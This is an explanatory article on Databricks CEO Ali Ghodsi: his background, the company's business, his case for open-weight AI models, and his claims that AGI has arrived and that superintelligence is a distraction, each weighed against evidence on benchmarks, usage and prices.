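# Ali Ghodsi on open AI models, AGI and AI risk

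## Who is Ali Ghodsi, and what does his company gain from open models?

Ali Ghodsi (born 1978) is an Iranian-Swedish-American computer scientist and the chief executive of Databricks, a San Francisco company that sells software for storing and analysing data and building AI systems with it. He founded the company with six others in 2013. In recent years he has also become prominent in debates about AI. He thinks that AI models should be open, so that anyone can download and change them, and that attempts to ban open models do harm. He also thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has already arrived, that the pursuit of superintelligence is a distraction, and that the risk of AI causing human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe (existential risk) is close to zero.

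AGI is AI that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks, but there is no agreed test for it. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told a Databricks conference in June 2026, "It's almost like AGI is a feeling, not a defined thing". SiliconANGLE's *The AGI moment?* (2026) reported both this remark and Ghodsi's own statement that AGI is here. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person at nearly all mental tasks. Ghodsi is sceptical of superintelligence and the warnings of catastrophe, but not of AGI.

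### From distributed systems to Spark

Ghodsi trained in distributed systems, the study of how to make many computers work together as one. He received his doctorate in 2006 from KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. His thesis was on distributed hash tables, which let a large group of computers store and find items without a central controller. In the scheme he studied, each step of a search divides the remaining candidates by a fixed number. If that number is 10, a search among a million machines takes about six steps. He taught briefly at KTH and moved to the University of California, Berkeley, as a visiting scholar in 2009.

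Ghodsi helped start two projects at Berkeley's AMPLab, Mesos and Spark. Mesos lets several data-processing systems share one cluster of machines, and some of Ghodsi's best-regarded research is on how to share a cluster fairly. Under his rule, dominant resource fairness, each user gets an equal fraction of the resource they use the largest fraction of. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ann's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of Bob's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. Ann runs three tasks, using 12 of the 18 gigabytes, and Bob runs two, using 6 of the 9 processors, so each gets two thirds of the resource they need most. Designers of later systems, including Hadoop's, adopted the idea.

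Ghodsi played a smaller part in Spark than his company's history might suggest. Matei Zaharia wrote the original version as a doctoral student in the AMPLab. He later co-founded Databricks, and in 2014 Spark's governing body put him in charge of the project (The Register, 2014). Ghodsi helped to start the project and co-wrote the 2015 paper on Spark SQL, which lets analysts query data in the standard database language. *Apache Spark*, an overview of the whole system by Zaharia, Xin and colleagues, lists Zaharia first and Ghodsi eleventh among its fourteen authors.

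Spark processes collections of data too big for one computer by dividing the data among many machines and combining their results. An earlier method, MapReduce, read from disk and wrote back to it at every stage, which is slow for programs that go over the same data repeatedly, as most machine learning does. Spark can hold the data in memory between passes. It also records the operations that produced each piece, so that when a machine fails, the others recompute only the missing part. Spark handles batch jobs, queries and machine learning, for which companies had been running separate specialised systems. Zaharia and colleagues describe the complexity and waste of combining those systems.

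### A business around free software

The Berkeley group began Spark in 2009 and published its code in 2010, according to Trader (2014). In 2013 they gave it to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. The foundation's checklist for the handover has an entry, dated 20 June 2013, for the papers transferring the rights. Apache's licence allows anyone to use the code, alter it and sell products based on it without paying. When the foundation made Spark a full project, it announced that more than 120 developers from 25 organisations had contributed within about eight months.

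Databricks therefore does not own Spark, the software from which it grew, and other firms could build on it too. In his 2014 slides, *Unified Big Data Processing with Apache Spark*, Zaharia listed four of them (Cloudera, MapR, Hortonworks and DataStax) as partners, and said his own company continued to develop the free program while offering a cloud service. Databricks makes its money from the cloud service. A bank that downloads Spark for free still has to rent machines, configure them, control who sees which records and fix whatever breaks. Databricks does that work and charges by usage.

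Free users did not become paying customers on their own. Ron Gabrisko, the chief revenue officer, joined when annual revenue was below $1 million. In an interview that 许 (Xu) summarised for Chinese readers in *10年，1百万美元到70亿美元ARR*, he said the sales staff learned that customers would pay for hosting, security, reliability, governance and the capacity to grow. Open code spread the technology, and the paid product handled the work of running it. Ghodsi began as head of engineering and has run the company on this model since becoming chief executive in January 2016, which covers most of its life.

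### Open and closed models

A language model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. The program that runs them is short by comparison, so anyone who has the weights essentially has the model. The developer of a *closed* model, such as Claude or the leading GPT models, keeps the weights and lets others use the model only as a service. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight* model, within the terms of its licence. An *open-source* model, strictly speaking, also comes with its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it. Ghodsi and the press often use "open source" for open-weight models too.

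What a user can do differs accordingly. Fine-tuning, in the table, means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

| Kind of model | Inspect | Fine-tune | Run privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Its answers only | Only if the developer offers this as a service | No; the developer or a partner hosts it |
| Open-weight | The parameters and internal workings, but not necessarily the training data | Yes, within the licence | Yes, on the user's own machines |
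| Open-source | The code and information about the data as well | Yes, and in principle retrain from the start | Yes |

A hospital may choose based on the last column, since patients' records need never leave its own computers. But letting people download a model also creates safety risks. A user with the parameters can train away the model's refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

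Spark is an imperfect precedent for open-weight models. Its users could read the code, correct it and send the corrections back, and over a hundred outsiders did. Nobody can read a model's parameters the way they read code, and a new version usually depends on one organisation being willing to pay for another round of training.

### Selling other people's models

Databricks entered the market for language models in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, with a small open model called Dolly. Its engineers took an existing open model with 6 billion parameters and trained it further on examples of instructions and answers. The company said Dolly could follow instructions much like ChatGPT, but released no formal benchmark results comparing the two. That June, Databricks agreed to buy MosaicML, a start-up whose tools helped businesses train their own models, for about $1.3 billion. In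 2024 it released a much larger open model, DBRX.

Since then, Databricks has put more of its effort into distributing models that others make. In 2025 it signed a five-year agreement with Anthropic and another with OpenAI, each valued at $100 million, and a four-year one with Google's parent company for the Gemini models. Customers reach all three companies' models through the Unity AI Gateway, which *Databricks valuation talks hit $225bn, nearly 20% above August* (Dina, 2026) lists among the company's additions this year. The gateway sets spending limits and can direct a task to a cheaper model. Open models are available alongside the closed ones, and Gabrisko advises customers to use a closed frontier model (one of the most capable available) for complex work and consider an open one for the rest.

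The suppliers are also competitors. On 11 November 2026, Databricks launched a new version of Genie, its assistant for office workers, one day after Anthropic released its own office tools (Oreskovic 2026, *Databricks' new Genie tool …*). Both companies want employees to use their tools when they have questions about the business.

Databricks has grown very fast on this mixture. It usually reports its revenue run-rate, which is recent revenue projected over a full year. The run-rate passed $4 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and a funding round that closed that September valued the company at more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Databricks Raises $1 Billion at a $100 Billion Valuation* (2025). By December, Databricks (2025) was reporting a run-rate of $4.8 billion and a valuation of $134 billion. On 13 August 2026, Databricks (2026) announced a run-rate above $7 billion,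 up more than 80% in a year, and $5 billion in new funding at a valuation of $190 billion. In November, the *Wall Street Journal* reported early talks about raising more at about $225 billion, though Dina cautions that the terms could still change. Because the company is private, these are figures that it chose to announce or that people close to it passed on.

Ghodsi told CNBC in June that the company's profit margins were shrinking because customers were deploying huge numbers of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), which had pushed up costs.

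### The commercial interest

An AI product for a business needs both a model and the business's data, and Databricks earns most of its money from storing, preparing and analysing data. Gabrisko put AI-related revenue at about $1.7 billion, roughly a quarter of the total. When one of two things that people use together gets cheaper, they tend to want more of the other. If the price of a model's answer fell by 90%, a retailer that could afford to have an agent check its hundred largest stores could have it check a thousand, and each check would use data held in Databricks and add to the retailer's bill there. Cheaper models would also ease the pressure on Databricks' margins.

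Databricks does best if models are interchangeable as well as cheap, because a customer who can easily switch suppliers has no reason to hand its data to any one of them. Gabrisko expects models to grow more alike. Their suppliers may come and go, in his view, but a company's data, its access rules and the meaning of its own terms will remain. Ghodsi made the sales argument when Databricks (2026) announced the first stage of its summer funding on 16 July, saying that businesses want "the best outcome per dollar" and the freedom to choose a model for each job.

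Open-weight models serve this interest well. Any firm with enough hardware can host one, so hosts compete on price. Competition from these models also limits what the closed laboratories can charge, and a ban on them would remove that limit.

His statements about AGI also fit the company's position. In June he told his customers that AI is already "plenty smart" and that the difficulty is getting it to work inside organisations. By his account, AI lacks context, meaning knowledge of an organisation's data, jargon and processes. "Getting this context into AI is harder than one can imagine," he said, according to SiliconANGLE, adding that Databricks had been working on this problem. If he is right, Databricks sells help with what AI lacks. If a far more intelligent model were about to appear, and could work out a company's affairs from disordered files, customers would have reason to spend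 their money on the model instead.

Ghodsi's support for open models does not fit his company's interests perfectly, however. Databricks also earns money from closed models, and it could keep selling access to Claude and GPT if open models vanished, though it would have less bargaining power. His support for openness also predates his commercial interest in it, since he was working on open-source software at Berkeley before Databricks existed. On the other side of the argument, OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models, and rules that kept open ones off the market would remove their cheapest competitors.

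The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invested nearly $14 million in Databricks in 2013, co-led its $1 billion round in September 2025 and invested again in August 2026. Several of the interviews in which Ghodsi sets out his views on AI took place on the firm's podcasts. The hosts work for a firm that profits when Databricks does, so their questions may be less critical than those of a disinterested interviewer.

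Ghodsi's commercial interest does not show that he is wrong, but it is a reason to check his claims against evidence he does not control. Much of what he says can be checked this way, using the price of a model's answers and its scores on independent tests. His estimate of existential risk is harder to check, so his interest is a stronger reason for caution there.

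## Why does he say open models will win, and are they winning?

In September 2023, Ghodsi predicted that open models will catch up with closed ones, a weaker claim than saying they will overtake them. He was speaking with Ben Horowitz of the investor a16z in *AI Food Fights in the Enterprise* (Ghodsi and Horowitz, 2023). He said that open source usually lags and the proprietary product is "way better", and that open source pulls ahead only in rare cases, such as Linux. When Horowitz asked whether that would happen with language models, Ghodsi answered, "It's hard to predict." He later said, "Eventually, open source catches up", and linked this to diminishing returns from making models larger. If that is the reason, the prediction depends on frontier progress slowing down, because otherwise open models could keep improving and stay just as far behind.

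### The arguments

Part of his case rests on companies' private data. In 2023 he gave the example of a manufacturer that wants to spot defects in pictures from its production line. With a good set of examples, he said, it can train a small model that is faster, cheaper and more accurate at this task than a very large one, although the small model cannot also answer physics questions or help with children's homework. Executives had also told him that they wanted to own the result and would not hand their data to OpenAI or Anthropic. Figures from Fireworks, which runs open models for other firms, give this some support. The company says that over 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). But Ghodsi has since shifted his emphasis from training models on a company's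 data to supplying them with context. This argument therefore favours open models less than it did in 2023, because closed models can use context just as well.

He also argues from cost, telling Horowitz that a company that can afford to train a giant model will still pay heavily every time someone uses it. This matters more with agents, which may call a model 20 or 50 times to finish one business process, according to Constellation Research. If a call costs six cents on a closed model and one cent on an open one, the closed model adds five cents to a chatbot's single answer but $2.50 to a process with fifty calls.

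More recently, Ghodsi has argued that no model keeps its lead for long. In *Databricks CEO on Unifying Data & AI Agents* (2026), a Bloomberg interview of 5 June, he said that frontier models now lose their dominance within about a month, and gave the example of Gemini, whose lead faded soon after its November release. Models do go out of date quickly. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' software to many different models. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), 81% of the gateway's tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in July went to models that had not been on it six months earlier.

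When customers switch models, the maker of the old model doesn't necessarily lose them. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in mid-2025 that only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Buyers have switched more readily since then, at least on Vercel's gateway, where three in four of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their model mix between June and July 2026. Even so, rapid turnover helps whoever releases the next good model, which may well be a closed lab.

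The argument from the history of software is the weakest, and Ghodsi has put it cautiously. He himself regards Linux as an exception. He gave Horowitz several reasons why open models might still keep up: weights leak, as those of Meta's first Llama model did; researchers without much hardware have to find more efficient methods; and a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. But he also said that anyone who trains a really good, gigantic model typically has no incentive to release it.

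### DBRX

Databricks had an incentive to favor open models, at least for a while, because it sold the tools for training them. In March 2024 it released DBRX, a general-purpose open-weight model. In a press release carried by AAP, *Databricks Launches DBRX, A New Standard for Efficient Open Source Models*, Ghodsi said DBRX should accelerate a trend among his customers, "as organizations replace proprietary models with open source models".

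DBRX is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary, or dense, language model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. The designers of a mixture-of-experts model divide much of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and add a small router, which scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. DBRX has 16 experts and uses 4 of them at a time. Databricks' *Introducing DBRX* gives 132 billion parameters in total, of which 36 billion are active on any input. These figures imply that each expert accounts for about 8 billion parameters across the layers, and that every token uses a further 4 billion or so:

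- total: 4 + (16 × 8) = 132 billion
- active: 4 + (4 × 8) = 36 billion

A token therefore needs roughly as much computation as in a 36-billion-parameter model, although the machines must still hold all 132 billion parameters in memory. Databricks measured two to three times as much output as from a dense model of the same total size. Earlier open models of this type, such as Mixtral, had 8 experts and used 2, which allows 28 combinations. Choosing 4 from 16 allows 1,820, or 65 times as many, and the company found this improved quality.

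DBRX was trained on 12 trillion tokens of text and code. The main work took three months on 3,072 Nvidia H100 processors. Databricks advertised a cost of $10 million, but in June 2026 Ghodsi said in Newcomer's *DATABRICKS CEO ALI GHODSI* that the company had spent about $20 million on the cluster, and that only $4 million of that went on the run that produced DBRX. The rest went on downtime, smaller trial runs and beginners' mistakes, so the price of a final training run understates what it costs to enter the field.

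The scores below come from the announcement. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, HumanEval is a programming test, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems. For Llama 2, the table gives the better score of the two versions Databricks compared.

| Test | DBRX | Mixtral Instruct | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.7% | 71.4% | 69.8% | 70.0% | 86.4% |
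| HumanEval | 70.1% | 54.8% | 32.2% | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| GSM8K | 66.9% | 61.1% | 54.1% | 57.1% | 92.0% |

DBRX was the best open model on these tests and clearly better than GPT-3.5, which was more than a year old. It was well behind GPT-4 except in programming, and Claude 3 Opus beat it on all three tests. Ghodsi had told Horowitz six months earlier that "all the benchmarks are bullshit", because the questions and answers to tests such as MMLU are on the web and end up in the training data. That is a reason to be cautious about his own company's results too.

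The DBRX licence forbade using the model or its outputs to improve another language model. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users also needed separate permission from Databricks.

DBRX led the open models for about three weeks, until Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 82% on MMLU by Meta's own measurement. Databricks appears never to have released a successor to DBRX. The episode supports Ghodsi's view that leads are short, but it also shows why a company might stop paying to train models that lead so briefly.

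### Chinese models

By the end of 2025 Ghodsi was talking mostly about other companies' open models, especially Chinese ones. According to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises a technology talk show, he said in December that Chinese laboratories, particularly Alibaba with its Qwen models, were helping to turn AI models into a commodity more quickly. He added that American start-ups were already distilling Chinese open models into products with American branding, and that people rarely discussed this in public. Distilling a model means training another on its outputs, which gives the new model much of the original's ability at a fraction of the cost. DBRX's licence had ruled out using its outputs this way.

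Other evidence suggests that he was right about how common Chinese models had become. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia, cites a count in which Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Sequoia also says that Western laboratories use Chinese models as teachers and that most American AI start-ups "seem" to have Chinese weights somewhere in their systems. The extent of distillation remains uncertain, though, because adapting a model's weights is different from distilling it.

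In the Bloomberg interview of June 2026 he went further, saying "Open source models are absolutely dominating", with the condition "when people have the choice to use them" (*Ali Ghodsi on AI model costs* reproduces the passage). He imagined asking a customer, "would you want to pay $30 million or $1 million?" The condition matters because some companies avoid Chinese models over security concerns.

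His ratio of thirty to one is possible but extreme. On Vercel's gateway in July, open models cost about a seventh as much per token as frontier labs' models, which would cut a $30 million bill to a little over $4 million. To reach thirty to one, a customer has to switch from an expensive supplier to one of the cheapest models available. Anthropic's tokens cost on average 2.2 times the gateway's mean price, while DeepSeek's V4 Flash tokens cost one sixteenth of the mean, a ratio of about 35 to one. Few companies could move all their work from Anthropic's models to V4 Flash without losing quality.

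### Capability

Closed models are still ahead on the hardest tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model then available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to outscore the model it was catching up with. The gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

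This lag does not seem to be shrinking. The institute's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), by Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech, found that the lag was shrinking up to mid-2025. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, open models took 27 weeks to match the best closed model in the first half of 2024, 17 weeks in the second half and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. The two methods differ, but together they suggest that open models gained ground until they were three or four months behind and have stayed there.

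Some specialised tests show a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity.

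The general figure probably also overstates how well open models do. Epoch AI points out that they tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. It also notes that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, in ways benchmarks do not measure well.

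But a four-month lag may not matter to most buyers. An insurer that needs to extract dates from claim forms gains nothing from a model that can do research mathematics. Open models now do a much wider range of work well enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work. They say that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from 2026, can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on another composite index, at 60% of the price. The top four models were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla also notes that the gap reopens with every release cycle.

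### Share of use

The evidence on whether open models are winning has turned sharply in Ghodsi's favour within a year. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models, from May to September 2025. Open models handled an average of 20.67% of the tokens and brought in 4.18% of the revenue. OpenRouter carried just under 1% of the market, and its customers had chosen a service that makes it easy to try alternatives, so Nagle and Yue think open models' share was probably even lower elsewhere.

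Open models' share rose fast in 2026. By July, Chinese open models alone accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's use, according to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. Data from Vercel's gateway show the change month by month. The August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
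|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

This looks very much like the domination Ghodsi described, and in the setting he specified, where customers have a choice. Developers on the gateway can switch models by changing one line of code. But when he spoke in early June, open models did not yet have a majority of the traffic there.

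The rest of the market looks different. Ramp handles companies' expenses, and among its customers that buy AI, 6.1% paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5% in January. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of 100 very large companies, describes "an emerging oligopoly", contrary to predictions that many open and closed competitors would split the market more evenly. Wang, Kahl and Xu all work for a16z, which has invested in Databricks and so has no obvious reason to play down open models.

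These findings are compatible because token share gives the most weight to the heaviest users. In June, when open models handled 29% of the gateway's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers had one in production. DeepSeek's V4 Flash alone accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens in July. A few firms whose agents use many tokens can change the open models' share substantially while most businesses keep paying for ChatGPT or Claude. None of these sources covers the open models that companies run on their own machines. Nathan Lambert, who maintains a public dashboard on the subject, calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026).

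### Share of revenue

Closed models still take most of the money. The obvious reply on Ghodsi's behalf is that low revenue is what cheap models would produce, and the arithmetic bears this out. If open models have a share *s* of the tokens and cost a fraction *p* of the closed price, their share of revenue is

*sp* / (*sp* + 1 − *s*)

Nagle and Yue found that open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones. With *s* at 0.207 and *p* at 0.157, the formula gives 3.9%, close to the 4.18% they reported. The small share of revenue therefore adds almost no information beyond the share of use and the price. At a sixth of the price, open models would need 86% of all tokens to bring in half of the revenue. When a customer moves its work to an open model and cuts its bill by five sixths, closed models lose that revenue and open models gain only a sixth as much.

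Competition between hosts explains much of the low price. Nagle and Yue counted 16 providers offering DeepSeek-V3 and two offering GPT-5. The prices customers pay have also fallen, as Ghodsi's argument implies they should. On Vercel's gateway, the average price per token fell 13.6% in July, entirely because customers moved work to cheaper models. It fell another 23.2% in August, when open models took the majority of tokens, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

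But the reply doesn't explain why anyone who can switch so easily pays the higher price. In July Anthropic received 65% of the spending on the gateway for 30% of the tokens. In coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. Nagle and Yue found that many users chose closed models even when an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks, and estimated that switching would have saved customers across the market $24.8 billion in 2025. They could not separate the possible reasons, which include habit, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models. Some of the extra money was probably wasted, but some probably bought reliability that benchmarks don't measure, since the premium is largest in demanding work where failures have serious consequences.

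Open models have begun to earn more of that money. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 together account for all of the rise in open models' share of spending on the gateway in July. They cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and customers were willing to pay that for work that closed models used to do.

Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, predicts that the businesses around open models will capture far more value than the frontier laboratories, with the revenue spread over many firms. Hosts, cloud companies and sellers of data software such as Databricks can profit from a model that they did not pay to train. The laboratory that did pay has to recover its costs from a product that others can sell for less, and Interconnects expected China's open-model laboratories to have funding difficulties as early as the second half of 2026. If they stop releasing their best weights, the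 supply of open models that Ghodsi's case now depends on will shrink, for the reason he gave Horowitz in 2023.

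## Why does he say AGI has arrived and superintelligence is a distraction?

Ghodsi thinks AI is already intelligent enough for most of what companies want from it. AGI has arrived by his definition, so he thinks the industry's main task is to get it working inside organisations. In his view, the race to superintelligence takes money and attention away from that.

He has made this case publicly since at least the autumn of 2025. On 10 September he discussed his vision for AI with David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, at the bank's technology conference, in a session that Goldman Sachs (2025) filmed. On 19 November, Business Insider's *Databricks CEO says AGI is already here* (2025) reported his complaint that Silicon Valley keeps moving the goalposts. In December he told TIME that Databricks could keep working even if all progress in AI stopped, and that it was not trying to build "super-God".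 According to TBPN Digest, he calls his approach "GSD AI", short for "get stuff done".

That month he also criticised how investors were funding AI, telling the Fortune Brainstorm AI conference that companies worth billions of dollars with no revenue were "clearly a bubble" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *CEO of a $134 billion software giant blasts companies*). He shared critics' worries about circular financing, in which, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's chips. He expected this to be "much, much, much worse" in twelve months. Even if he was right, a bubble would not show that superintelligence is out of reach. The internet succeeded even though investors overpaid for internet companies in the 1990s.

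He repeated the AGI claim to a Stanford class in spring 2026, and in June to Bloomberg and at his company's Data + AI Summit. It is unclear when he came to this view. In October 2023 he told Beltran (2023) that in ten years nobody would be eligible to run a Fortune 500 company without being well versed in data and AI, but that prediction does not depend on AGI. He has doubted the value of scale since at least 2023, when he told Horowitz that larger models brought diminishing returns.

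### The AMPLab definition

At the summit, Ghodsi said that AGI is here "by leaps and bounds" under the definition he and his colleagues used at Berkeley's AMPLab in 2009. His example, in *Ali Ghodsi, Co-founder and CEO, Databricks kicks off Data + AI Summit* (2026), was an advanced topology problem that frontier models can solve. It comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which he said the models score 50%.

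Ghodsi cites no document for the 2009 definition, so it rests on his memory of conversations. In the fullest account, given by TIME, the machine would be able to talk, reason and spot patterns in huge quantities of data. Today's models easily do all three, so if his memory is accurate, he is right that researchers would once have called them AGI.

But people sometimes have a good reason to move the goalposts. Many once thought that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess at the highest level. Then a program that could do nothing else beat the world champion, and people concluded that chess had been a poor test. The Berkeley researchers may likewise have assumed that a machine able to talk and reason would be able to do the rest of what people do. Ghodsi himself seems disappointed with what met the definition. "It's kind of like, never meet your heroes," he told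 TIME, adding that it was "not that impressive". His disappointment may well be a sign that the definition left something out.

Others define AGI more strictly. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. A model that outdoes professors at topology would fail this standard if it could not learn a new office routine as a typical adult can. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is stricter still and requires the full range of human mental abilities, including invention. He has suggested training a system only on what physicists knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Ghodsi could fairly object that almost no human would pass this test, but Hassabis's standard is what human minds have shown to be possible, which is well beyond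 an average person's abilities.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also said in March 2026 that AGI is here. However, Kahn (2026) notes in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that recent research papers contradict this and propose new ways to measure AGI. Greg Brockman said at Ghodsi's own summit that AGI is "a feeling", which avoids the dispute by giving up on a definition. Without a definition, it is hard to use AGI's arrival as a premise for deciding what to build next, as Ghodsi does.

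### The shows of hands

When Bloomberg's interviewers asked him on 4 June for his evidence, Ghodsi described an informal poll. He said that when he asks audiences whether they believe we have AGI, about 10% raise their hands. When he then asks whether frontier models are smarter than most of the people they work with, most of the time, about 90% do. He said in *Databricks CEO: We Don't Need AI To Get Smarter* (2026) that he had done this twenty or thirty times. At the summit, he said about 5% raise their hands for the first question.

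Ghodsi thinks the gap means that people already have AGI but will not call it that. If his percentages are right, at least 80% of the audience think both that models are smarter than most of their colleagues and that AGI has not arrived. They may be inconsistent, as he implies, or they may mean more by AGI than being smart. In that case, most of his listeners reject his definition.

The poll is also very rough. Ghodsi estimates the numbers by eye, people raise their hands in front of their peers, and those who come to hear him are probably keener on AI than most. The word "smarter" is vague, so someone who has just watched a model write a good report in a minute may be thinking of its speed and general knowledge.

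A model that is smarter than a colleague may still be unable to do the colleague's job, which usually consists of many connected tasks. Suppose closing a company's monthly accounts takes 50 steps, the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and nobody catches its mistakes. If the errors are independent, it completes the whole job without a mistake only 61% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). At 99.9% per step, it does so 95% of the time. A less intelligent accountant may do better by noticing an odd invoice and phoning the supplier.

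Epoch AI tested six models on this kind of work, using 11 realistic tasks from its researchers' own jobs, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, to find out whether AI could automate the institute. Mantell and Stewart (2026) answered "not yet" in *The Epoch Brief* in October. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six models had fallen short of the standard the institute expects of an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the institute's index of capabilities and would presumably score higher than most of its staff on a topology exam. The result comes from only one small research institute, but it is direct evidence that being smart is different from being able to do a job.

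### Context and intelligence

Ghodsi would probably attribute such failures to missing context. He told the Stanford class that every company has a person who "knows everything", and that AI makes "stupid mistakes" because it lacks that person's knowledge, according to Summify's *Stanford MS&E435 Economics of the AI Supercycle* (2026), an automated summary. An exam question, by contrast, contains nearly everything needed to answer it, apart from general knowledge the model already has. This would explain why a model can do well on Humanity's Last Exam and badly at office work.

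Databricks' proposed remedy is Genie Ontology, a map of a company's knowledge that records, for example, what a document is about and who has read it. Ghodsi compares it to Google's index of the web. Without such a map, he told Bloomberg in *Context Needed to Reach AGI, Says Databricks CEO* (2026), an agent has to open documents one at a time, which is slow and expensive. The analysts Dave Vellante and George Gilbert agree with him that AGI has arrived in practice. In SiliconANGLE's *Forget AGI. The real prize is enterprise AGI* (2026), they argue that the most valuable intelligence will be the kind each company builds from its own data, rules and unwritten knowledge.

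Intelligence alone can't supply some context, such as a discount that a sales manager agreed over the phone and never wrote down. But a new employee also arrives without context, and acquires it over a few months by asking questions, watching colleagues and remembering the answers. People can typically do this, so by Legg's definition an AI that needs someone else to assemble its context is not yet AGI. The title of the Bloomberg interview, which took place on the day of the summit, implies much the same by describing context as something AI still needs to reach AGI.

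Companies could test the claim by giving a model everything a good employee knows about a task and seeing whether it does the work. If it still fails, it lacks reliability or intelligence. In December 2025 Ghodsi told TIME that Databricks could get good quality from small agents trained for specific tasks because "we're cheating and we're doing boring AI". If general models needed that much help with particular jobs, they probably lacked more than context.

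In the Stanford class he also appealed to the history of electricity, drawing on "The Dynamo and the Computer", a 1990 paper by the Stanford economist Paul David. Factories began replacing steam with electricity around 1880, but widespread gains in productivity took until about 1920. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the old layout. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. Ghodsi said offices later repeated the mistake with personal computers by using them as typewriters and filing the printouts.

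Databricks had a similar experience with connectors, the programs that bring in data from other companies' software. One person with a language model could build a basic connector in two days, but the company's process, with its product managers, testing and dedicated engineers, took nine months. Adding AI to that process only cut the time to seven and a half months. Staff then redesigned the process. They spent less time gathering requirements, outsourced the setup of the other companies' systems and worked on several connectors in parallel. They shipped seven connectors in one quarter.

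This is good evidence that organisations can waste a capable technology. It is weaker evidence for the importance of context, because a change in management sped up the work. At Fortune's conference Ghodsi named other obstacles: fear of hackers, lawyers who scrutinise every model policy, and data scattered across 40 years of software from different vendors. In June he told Bloomberg that security approvals were the main constraint on adoption. Even perfect context would not remove the need for those approvals.

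The electricity comparison also has a weakness. A sufficiently capable AI could help to reorganise the company that uses it, which electric motors could not do for factories. The delay could then be much shorter than 40 years. Even a long delay would not make building more capable AI a waste of effort.

### How far adoption lags

Ghodsi's claim that most companies get far less from AI than it could give them is well supported. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that AI's impact is "nowhere near evenly distributed across the economy today" and expect it to become less even. They add that many tasks do not justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, let alone that of a more powerful successor. This supports Ghodsi's view, because a smarter model would mostly add cost to those tasks.

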